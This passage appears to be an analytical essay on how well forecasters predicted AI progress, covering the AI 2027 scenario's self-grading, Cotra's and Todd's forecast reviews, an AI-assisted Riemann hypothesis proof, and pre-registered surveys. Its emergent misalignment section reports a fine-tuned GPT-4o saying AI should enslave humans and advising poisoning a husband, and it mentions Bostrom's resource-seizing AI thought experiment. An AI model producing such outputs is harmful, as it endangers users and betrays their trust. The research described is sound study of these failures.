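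The FrontierMath score for 2025 shows why both parts matter. At most a quarter of the experts had a best guess as high as the actual score of 40.7 percent, which suggests that the result surprised the field. But the typical expert's 75th percentile was 41.3 percent, so that expert gave slightly more than a one-in-four chance to a score at least as high as the actual one. Most experts guessed too low, but they had little reason to be very surprised. For the end of 2030, 23 percent of the experts had a best guess of at least 90 percent. If the record reaches 90 percent before then, the claim that "experts did not foresee it" will be true of the median expert but false of almost a quarter of the panel.

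That minority might have had insight or might give high numbers to everything. A reader can't distinguish these explanations from a one-off survey, but can do so from the panel's monthly answers by also checking the questions on which the same people predicted more than happened.

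## Scenarios, bets and dated statements by individuals

Panels publish medians, so it is hard to identify a member who foresaw an outcome. Scenarios, bets and personal statements are tied to named people. They often include reasons, which readers can check separately from the result. A bet also shows that someone was willing to risk money on the claim.

The weakness of these records is that nobody fixes the questions in advance or collects the answers. People quote a statement when it comes true or turns out laughably wrong, and forget most of the others. It therefore helps when forecasters grade all their own predictions.

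### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario that narrates AI development from 2025 to the end of 2027. During 2027, AI progresses from doing all coding work to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, concluded in February 2026 that progress on its quantitative predictions for 2025 was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). In July they revised this to about 75 percent after more data came in.

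They gave each number a pace multiplier, which is 1 if events move as fast as the scenario and 0.5 if they move half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared. The scenario had AI companies reaching $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value by October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

The overall figure depends on how one averages these multipliers. Averaging by category gave between 58 and 66 percent, while the mean across individual predictions was 75 percent and the median 84. Suppose a scenario makes six predictions about computing power, all on pace, and one prediction on each of two other subjects, both running at 40 percent. The average over predictions is 85 percent, but the average over the three categories is 60. Averaging over predictions lets the subject with the most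 predictions dominate, while averaging over categories can give one unreliable figure as much weight as six others together. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the average over individual predictions a worse indicator. That view is defensible, but authors can avoid having to defend a choice of average later by fixing the rule when they publish the scenario.

The choice of averaging rule alone moves the projected date of superintelligence by up to a year and a half. Stretching the scenario's timeline from April 2025 onward puts superintelligence around the end of 2029 at 58 percent of the scenario's pace, in mid-2029 at 65 percent and in mid-2028 at 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo put it in mid-2030, because they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

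Some individual grades are also open to dispute. On METR's measure of task length, at 80 percent success, AI was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the original graph, which contained an error. The right figure for checking a claim of foresight is 0.66, because the graph is what readers could see at the time. The 1.04 figure suggests that the underlying model predicted progress better than the graph did.

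The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted. However, the 72 seems to be OpenAI's best-of-five figure for o3, the same one that misled participants in the AI Digest survey. If so, part of the shortfall arose because the starting point was too high.

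### What it means that authors grade themselves

Authors who grade their own predictions know what they meant, which helps with vague sentences but also makes it easy to be generous. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would take instructions through the chat programs Slack and Teams. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't find especially heavy use of this kind, but they thought the prediction was correct in spirit because people were using agents more autonomously. A stricter grader could have marked it wrong.

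For other items, the authors made both the forecast and the measurement. They graded AI's contribution to AI research as behind pace, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was contributing in early 2025. They also judged that no company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, but warned that companies disclose too little to rule one out.

Self-grading probably didn't distort the main result much here. The authors found that their scenario had been too fast, which isn't a result someone would seek to protect a reputation, and they published a spreadsheet grading every quantitative prediction. The claim that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace deserves more caution.

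Grading the scenario is also different from grading its authors' beliefs. At the time of the review, Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. At the observed pace, with their adjustment for slower growth, full coding automation would come in mid-2028. Progress could therefore be slower than the scenario predicted and still faster than either author's median forecast.

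### Ten forecasts, scored early

In January 2026, Cotra published ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. For each of five subjects, she chose one task that she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of being able to do and a harder one that she put at about 20 percent. She scored the predictions on August 13 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Subject | Task at 80% | Status in August | Task at 20% | Status in August |
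|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not yet, but on track | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
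| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent original text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Arguably done |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI should accomplish about five of the ten tasks by the end of December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). At a steady rate, it would have accomplished about three at the time of the count, when some 60 percent of the period had passed. A strict count gives two, and a generous one, which includes the visual novel and the paper, gives four. Cotra's impression was that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. The generous count fits that impression, but the strict count suggests that progress was slower than she had predicted.

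By August, AI agents had found computer-checked answers to more than a dozen open mathematical questions. When Cotra posted that her prediction had been beaten, several people replied that agents still couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper on their own. She counted it as beaten "in spirit" because in January she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, although the prediction's wording required a paper.

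Cotra delegated much of the checking to two AI models, Fable and Sol. Fable judged that the birthday party had probably happened without anyone documenting it, while Sol judged that it probably hadn't happened. She found Sol's judgment more convincing. Even perfect checking would leave a second flaw, which is that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify. Such tasks tend to be easier for AI, so fast progress on them may not carry over to other work.

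### Comparing groups of forecasters

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd published a broader comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which looked at 18 months of forecasts. Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. According to Todd, anyone who read a leader's "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done pretty well.

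The finding about leaders is the least secure. Superforecasters and experts answered set questions with fixed deadlines, whereas leaders make remarks in interviews and essays, so the result depends on which remarks are included. Todd's correction is also imprecise, with an upper end three times its lower end, and he arrived at it after seeing what happened.

The evidence that the other groups were too cautious is better, and it includes Todd's own record on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. He forecast that AI would score 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, by the end of 2026, which was well above the experts' average forecast. He says the actual score at the end of 2025 was 53 percent. The institute reported 33 percent for GPT-5.2 that December, but his forecast was too low by either figure.

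His FrontierMath forecast is harder to grade because he may be misremembering which year it was for. He recalls predicting 32 percent for the end of 2026, and AI reached 94 percent by September. But he also recalls being more optimistic than most, and 32 percent for 2026 would have been rather pessimistic, since the panel's median expert predicted 31 percent for the end of 2025 and 55 percent for 2027. If his forecast was for 2025, when the record reached about 40 percent, he was off by only about 8 points. The panel's stored answers could show which year he forecast.

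Todd names two causes of his errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also hadn't appreciated that, when scores on a new benchmark are low, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

Forecasts of AI revenue were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* had its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Todd and most forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

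*2025 in AI predictions* came to nearly the opposite conclusion about forecasts for 2025. However, it graded predictions that people had chosen to make, while Todd relied largely on panels that answered questions set by the organizers.

### A famous problem falls

Todd found that almost no one had predicted AI's progress in mathematics. The clearest case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has an exact date and unusually many earlier forecasts.

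The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for the solution to each.

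On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

Public judgments from that summer gave little hint of this. On August 10, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged the problem "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier. The same month, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) described AI models as "nowhere near as capable" as experienced academic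 mathematicians. Both judgments were about August and may have been fair then, but they were useless for predicting the situation in November.

OpenAI gave a more informative sign on October 6, when it announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians regarded as a stepping stone. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even the weaker statement proved in his lifetime, and that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

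### What forecasters had expected

A November 2025 copy of the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) lists the crowd's date for a related question on the Riemann hypothesis as December 2059, based on 21 forecasters. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the projection was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and was 2035 just before the announcement. He warns against treating these dates as live predictions because many members don't update their numbers. He assumes the crowd really expected a date earlier than 2035, but not nearly as early as 2026.

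Another Metaculus forecast moved in the wrong direction, toward a later date. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when an AI will settle a Millennium problem without help. The median forecast was December 2033 in January 2025. By June 2026 it was December 2035, and the probability of a date before 2030 had fallen from 39 to 26.5 percent. With only 14 to 20 people forecasting, a few people joining or leaving could have produced this shift. Still, the forecasts give no evidence that members saw the event getting closer.

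Larger groups also expected a long wait. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. He himself estimated a 7 percent chance for December 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the panel's median probabilities that AI will solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2030 as 20.4 percent for experts and 20.5 percent for superforecasters.

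The newsletter Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem in the last weeks of 2026, which makes the proof a surprise of 3.3 bits. Claude gave the most extreme forecast. Asked about a 40-day window, it put the chance at 0.05 percent, or 11 bits, and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. The length of the window suggests that the question came after the announcement, which Claude apparently didn't know about. Claude later said its biggest error was not treating the fact that it was asked the question as a clue.

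Some low forecasts were right. In clearthis and Caracoa's Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, the crowd gave a 1 percent chance of this happening before July 2025, and it didn't happen. Anyone who had predicted every year since 1859 that the Riemann hypothesis would stay unsolved that year would have been right every time until 2026, so such forecasts show very little about what a person understood.

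A few people came much closer on the Millennium problems generally. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster the institute interviewed, recalls Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saying in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. Press reports suggested he meant the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. OpenAI solved that problem in September 2026, so Hassabis had the wrong company but was only a few months off. Mayland weighted this statement heavily and gave 40 percent for 2030, twice the panel's median. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with predicting the progress in mathematics in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

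Prices after the proof also show how surprised people were. On real-money markets, the probability that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent within about a week, which is about a 19-fold increase in the odds. As Mowshowitz argues, people who had expected a proof in 2026 would have had no reason to revise their views that much.

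### A bet, a remark and a story

On December 21, 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt at even odds that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved by the end of 2026. Schwartz won $200. This is a good record, with a named person, a deadline and money, but it contains less information than it seems to. Accepting even odds implies that Schwartz, if he was betting to win, put the chance above 50 percent and that Litt put it below, but Litt's estimate could have been 45 percent or 1 percent. The bet also didn't mention AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo was working without AI on a separate proof of more than 900 pages, and if he had finished it in time, Schwartz would still have won.

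In March 2025, Litt joked about a person who thinks AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 but that Apple won't have a Siri based on a language model until 2027. The joke had the right year for the proof, but Litt had bet the other way.

Litt, a well-known skeptic, changed his mind about his other bet, which is on a question related to the Riemann proof. According to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), in March 2025 he gave Tamay Besiroglu 3-to-1 odds that AI would not, by 2030, autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Those odds break even at a 25 percent chance of losing, so Litt presumably thought the chance was lower than that. In February 2026, nine months before the Riemann proof, he publicly wrote that he expected to lose, which implies a chance above 50 percent.

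Terence Tao, whom many consider the world's best living mathematician, became the standard example of an expert who got it wrong. Four accounts of what he said in October 2026 differ in a way that matters:

- Mowshowitz's newsletter reproduces a list of failed predictions, in which Tao says the hypothesis needs "something beyond current AI… maybe 2050".
- Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Tao thought humans and AI might manage it *by* 2050.
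- The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* has him saying that nobody could expect a solution *before* 2050, and that it would take people and machines together, a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics.
- Understanding AI has him speculating that an AI-assisted proof might come *in* 2050.

A proof in 2026 doesn't contradict Tao if he said "by 2050", but he was wrong by 24 years if he said "not before 2050". All four accounts are second-hand, and the only one that quotes him has a gap in the middle of the quotation. Grading his prediction fairly would require the original statement, including how sure he sounded.

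It is also still unclear whether Tao's reason was right. In March 2026 he said that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. James Maynard of Oxford thinks it's too early to say how much of the proof is new theory and how much uses existing techniques. Tao may turn out to have been right about what the proof required but wrong about how soon AI could supply it.

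Tao also made a prediction that came true. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, which appeared by December 2025, he predicted that within a few years AI would sweep through the literature and suddenly solve thousands of conjectures, "a few" of them high-profile. In October 2026 OpenAI released about 700 results at once. After the Riemann proof, McBurnett (2026) wrote in *After the heroes* that Tao "saw this coming", referring to an interview in which Tao said that mathematics was leaving its heroic age for an industrial one. So within the same few weeks, people cited Tao both as having foreseen this and as having missed it.

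The prediction that looks most accurate is a July 20, 2026 post by a user called Myk. It begins "It's November 21st, 2026. The Riemann hypothesis falls", and describes this as the last in a long series of mathematical triumphs. The independent groups confirmed the proof on that date. Mowshowitz presents Myk as having expected the proof.

The rest of the post makes this doubtful. The proof in the post fits in a tweet, whereas the real one has 17 million lines. In February 2027 someone shows that the halting problem rests on a confusion, and two days later "Goedel falls". Both are proved theorems, about what computers can decide and what formal systems can prove, so further progress can't overturn them. Later in the post, researchers discover that scale is a dimension of space. The post is fiction with dates, and nothing in it indicates how likely Myk thought any of the events were. Someone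 who picked a day at random from the rest of 2026 would have had about a 1-in-80 chance of hitting either the release or the confirmation, and many people were posting about AI and mathematics that summer. Myk did correctly expect a rapid series of mathematical results that year, which many experts didn't.

### Where the rules and the event part ways

Many of the forecasts above may never count as wrong, or may count as wrong for odd reasons, because of their resolution criteria.

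Metaculus requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. According to the Hindustan Times, Claude wasn't working autonomously, because Alpöge knew enough to steer it. He hasn't revealed his prompts or how much computing power he used, so outsiders can't tell who contributed what. He says he guided the work to the right starting point and Claude then "far outpaced" him. Claude's write-up of the argument ran to 250,000 pages, and Alpöge declined to publish it because he thought it unreadable.

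Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* separates the possible outcomes better. In February 2026 its traders gave a 20 percent chance to a proof by humans and AI together, 3 percent to one by an AI model alone, 1.7 percent to one by humans alone and 75 percent to no proof. If the market resolves to a joint proof, the surprise is a modest 2.3 bits. But a proof counts only if it is peer reviewed and published in a prestigious journal, so the market could resolve to "no proof" even if a proof exists.

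The distinction between an AI proof and a joint one can also change while people are betting. In March 2026, the creator of another Manifold market, on when AI will solve major mathematical problems, added a rule that a proof might count as a collaboration if it depends on human-written work less than three months old.

The expert panel's question depends on the Clay Institute, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. Mayland noticed the two-year rule and gave a probability of only 2 percent for 2027, because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. He will get a nearly perfect score for 2027, even though AI solved two Millennium problems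 in 2026. His forecast showed skill in reading the rules, but it is little evidence of what he thought AI could do.

| Forecast | Condition that matters | Does the November proof meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and Litt's bet | Any proof by the end of 2026 | Yes |
| Metaculus, AI solves a Millennium problem | AI works independently; journal publication | No |
| Manifold, who proves it by 2028 | Peer review and a prestigious journal | Not yet |
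| Expert panel, by 2030 | Clay Institute's recognition, at least two years after publication | Late 2028 at the very earliest |

The institute has recognized only one Millennium problem as solved, the Poincaré conjecture, and did so seven years after the proof was published. A similar delay would push recognition of both 2026 solutions past 2030. The experts' forecast of 20.4 percent would then have an excellent Brier score of 0.04, compared with 0.63 if the institute acts in time. The institute is still discussing whether to pay the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the rules date from before AI.

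### Whether the problem had been named as a warning sign

After the proof, Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". AI had solved many famous problems in 2026, and one could suspect that they were simply the ones that happened to suit it. If Yudkowsky's claim is true, that objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had picked it beforehand.

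The Riemann hypothesis had appeared in writing about dangerous AI. Understanding AI cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so. People usually credit an older version of the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, generally without a date. In this thought experiment, the hypothesis is an example of a harmless-sounding goal that could absorb unlimited resources, and another hard problem would serve equally well. The danger comes from an AI that is already immensely powerful. The thought experiment doesn't imply that a proof would be a sign of danger.

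Two dated uses come closer to a signal. In October 2024, the MIT number theorist Andrew Sutherland said in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim because Sutherland is outside the AI safety community.

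The other is Yudkowsky's own post of December 22, 2024. He asked readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the hypothesis, and told them to feel that way immediately, because the news would predictably come later "if we're not all dead before then". He named the problem and said that an AI would solve it, but gave no date. He also wrote that he had reacted to parts of this news in 1996, 2001, 2003 and 2015. These are recollections, and only texts from those years could confirm them.

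Other people made the dated forecasts. Schwartz's bet had a deadline but no warning, and Myk's story named a day but gave no probability. None of these records contains both the warning and a date.

So people had named the problem in advance, and at least two of them had treated a proof as ominous. The claim that it was the single most obvious sign, and had been for thirty years, is stronger and would require a count of the other signs people proposed in that time. Without one, the problem could seem to have been the agreed signal just because it was famous and people were likely to choose it as an example of very hard mathematics.

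### What the proof is a sign of

Yudkowsky's interpretation of the event doesn't depend on that history. He argues that the methods behind the proof should generalize to making AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at building AI. He compares the event to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which isn't yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that could enrich it to that level.

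Understanding AI takes this seriously but also raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence needed for the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Cotra's scores from August are consistent with this, since AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but not close to planning a wedding. Alpöge's part in the work is another reason for caution, because an AI that can do such work with an expert's guidance may not be able to do it alone.

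The two readings agree about planning weddings, which nobody can check with a proof assistant, so Cotra's results don't count against Yudkowsky. They differ on whether AI research is more like proving theorems or planning a wedding. Some parts of AI research are easy to test, such as whether a change makes training cheaper, but the choice of which questions to pursue is much harder to test. If the proof's methods carry over, AI capabilities should improve noticeably faster in the coming months, which Understanding AI considers possible. Yudkowsky places the danger in the "unpredictably immediate future", a claim that no date could show to be wrong.

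## Predictions written down before an experiment or training run is reported

The bets and posts in the last section exist because someone happened to write about the right subject in time. A researcher with an unpublished result can instead ask people who don't know the result to predict it, record their answers, and publish both together.

In *Predict science to improve science*, the economists DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) argued for recording predictions of research results across science. Scientists judge a new result partly by how surprising it is, but they have no systematic way to record what they expected before the study. With predictions on file, researchers can compare a result with the average expert forecast as well as with the assumption of no effect. A study that finds no effect then becomes interesting if experts had expected a large one. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving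 the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes the website that the three economists proposed for collecting forecasts. Researchers post a survey that takes 5 to 15 minutes, and mostly professors and graduate students answer it. Researchers can also look at the forecasts before running the study and measure more carefully where forecasters are unsure.

The method suits AI behavior because a researcher can write the question just after seeing the behavior. Contest organizers need a question before anyone knows the answer, so they tend to use existing benchmarks, few of which measure behavior, and they can't ask about a behavior nobody has thought of. The drawback is that respondents learn from the question that the behavior is possible. Their answers show how likely they think it is after reading about it, but not whether they would have thought of it themselves. In Stirling's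 terms, the poll measures uncertainty but can't detect ignorance. Asking an open question first, such as "What do you think will happen?", would help.

### The emergent misalignment survey

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as one would expect, but it also sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, chose leading Nazis as dinner guests, and advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

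After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave answers like these 20 percent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The original GPT-4o almost never did. Training on secure versions of the same code didn't have this effect, and training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class mostly didn't either.

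The researchers hadn't predicted this themselves. They had trained the model for a project on whether models can describe their own behavior. It rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40, and Betley wondered whether the second rating might be accurate. Owain Evans, who leads the group, told Filan (2025) in a podcast interview that no theory had led the researchers to look for the effect.

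Before releasing the emergent misalignment paper, Owain Evans and his colleagues surveyed AI and AI safety researchers. Respondents judged how surprising or expected each item would be on a long list of possible experimental results, which included the real results among other plausible ones. They found the real ones "highly surprising", especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to Evans's announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *On Emergent Misalignment*. The announcement doesn't give the number of respondents or their average ratings. Evans later called it a "little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*.

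Mixing real results with invented ones keeps respondents from guessing the answer. If the survey had asked only whether the model would praise Hitler, respondents might have reasoned that nobody would ask unless it had. Claude missed a clue of this kind when someone asked it about the Riemann hypothesis. The mix also helps with respondents who call everything surprising, because researchers can check whether they rated the real results as more surprising than the invented ones. That comparison depends on which invented results the researchers chose, since almost any real result would seem surprising next to dull ones.

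The survey's main weakness is that it asked for ratings instead of probabilities. "Highly surprising" might mean 10 percent to one respondent and 0.1 percent to another, or 3.3 bits of surprise versus 10. Without probabilities, readers can't calculate a Brier score or a Bayes factor between two respondents. The survey is good evidence that the result went against the intuitions of the researchers who answered, but it was small and its head count wasn't published, so it can't show that nobody expected the result.

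### People who said they weren't surprised

Soon after the announcement, a reader called Will told Evans that the result seemed straightforward, since the researchers had deliberately trained the model to work against its users. Evans replied that researchers who didn't already know the result hadn't expected it. Will accepted this and said he disagreed with those researchers.

Mowshowitz thinks most people who said they had expected the result were misdescribing what they had thought beforehand. The survey can't establish this, because the people who claimed foresight may not have taken it. Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, asked why those who now found the result obvious had never mentioned it before.

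Other people's reactions support the survey. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he "wouldn't have called this outcome", though he thought it might be the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that a model's good traits are tangled up with one another. Another commenter had expected the model to become less capable in general and to volunteer hacking advice when asked about code, but nothing broader. Both knew the result when they wrote, but hindsight bias would have pushed them toward claiming they had foreseen it, so their admissions are fairly credible.

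Colin Fraser, who also took part in the discussion, said he had predicted the result and was still surprised. He had earlier predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. Mowshowitz counts this as correct but gives it little credit, which is reasonable because the prediction was so broad. If "something strange will happen" covers 50 equally likely outcomes, each has a probability of at most 2 percent, so the one that occurs is still a surprise of at least 5.6 bits.

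In a later online discussion, someone made the same general claim more carefully. They said they had long expected training to generalize in strange ways that nobody could specify, and that emergent misalignment was one example. This view does not require anyone to have predicted the particular form. One could test it by counting how often new fine-tuning experiments produce effects that a prior survey rated as unlikely. A single striking case is consistent with this view, but also with the view that such effects are rare.

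Some responses to the result included new predictions. Mowshowitz reports that Claude 3.7 gave an 85 percent chance that the effect would also appear in a base model, one that hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. It later did, a surprise of only 0.2 bits. Janus expected stronger models of the same kind to show a stronger effect. Evans told Filan that GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave misaligned answers much more often than GPT-4o on the main questions, perhaps 60 percent of the time instead of 20, though he wasn't sure of the figure. Both predictions are narrow and came after the original finding was known, but they are still better evidence of understanding than saying that the finding was obvious.

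### Explaining a result after the fact

By 2026, several papers had made the effect look less mysterious. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that it is predictable from the model as it was before the harmful training. They tested this as follows:

1. They ran the original model on the prompts from the training data and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They averaged these into a central point.
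2. They measured how far each of 822 other prompts lay from that point.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the harmful data and had another AI model rate how evil its answer to each of the 822 prompts was.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that models gave more evil answers to prompts closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. They also found that activations from before fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterward.

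This is real predictive power, but on a different question from the survey's. A rank correlation indicates which prompts will draw the worst answers, not whether any answers will be bad. Li and colleagues also selected prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way, averaged them in groups of up to 20, and reported the best-performing layer of each network, although they show that the pattern holds across many layers. These choices make sense for someone who already knows about the effect, but in early 2025 nobody had a reason to make the measurement. Li and colleagues write that Betley's group discovered the effect by accident. A good explanation ought to make a result look less surprising, so having one in 2026 is no evidence that anyone expected the result in 2024.

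The simplest explanation, that a model trained to harm users will turn out harmful, may not be sufficient. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on data that expressed odd but harmless preferences, such as aesthetic ones. Of 918 coherent answers from the model trained on aesthetic preferences, 54 (5.9 percent) counted as misaligned, close to the insecure-code model's rate on the larger question set. Someone who found the original result obvious because the training data was malicious would presumably have predicted almost no misaligned answers from this model.

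Others doubt the effect is as large as it sounds. One critic pointed out that on the questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 5.7 percent of the time, compared with 5.2 percent for a jailbroken model trained to comply with harmful requests. If that comparison is right, much of the original surprise depends on the selected questions, where the gap was far wider. The objection is weaker against later work, in which models trained on bad medical or financial advice gave malicious answers 40 percent of the time, according to Quanta Magazine.

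The effect can also depend on trivial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and models with similar rates can misbehave in different ways. A future survey should therefore ask for the probability of a particular result on a particular test, because a prediction such as "the model will become misaligned" leaves the judge, threshold and questions to be chosen later.

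### A trial in which experts expected too much of AI

METR's trial of AI coding tools comes closer to that standard because the forecasters predicted a number. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task, so no one could have known the result when the programmers made their forecasts.

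Becker and colleagues also asked economists and machine learning experts to predict the outcome. These experts received a detailed description of the trial, including the projects and the share of programmers who had used AI tools before. They could earn up to $50 each, according to the formula

payment = max(0, $50 × (1 − (true ratio − guessed ratio)²)),

where the ratio is the average time without AI divided by the average time with it. The table applies this formula to each group's average forecast.

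| Forecast | Change in time when AI is allowed | Payment for such a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% less | $18 |
| Machine learning experts | 38% less | $20 |
| The programmers themselves | 24% less | $39 |
| "No change" | 0% | $49 |
| Measured result | 19% more | $50 |

All three groups were wrong about the direction of the effect, and an expert who had guessed "no change" would have earned nearly the full amount. The trial was small, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent more time, but even the lower end is far from every group's forecast. Because the experts gave single numbers, nobody can tell whether a person who guessed 38 percent less time thought a slowdown was quite possible or had ruled it out.

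The programmers still believed afterward that AI had cut their time by 20 percent. They gave this estimate from experience, without being told the outcome, so it wasn't hindsight bias. But people can misjudge what happened even when they watched it happen, which is a problem for any check that relies on participants to report the result.

Experts had some reason for optimism, because benchmark scores were rising quickly and earlier experiments, though on artificial tasks, had found that AI made programmers 21 or 56 percent faster. But the trial measured what people got done with AI, which depends on more than the capability a benchmark measures. Experts on the forecasting panels mostly underestimated benchmark progress during the same period, so making every expert forecast about AI more optimistic would have improved their predictions of scores but worsened the prediction for this trial.

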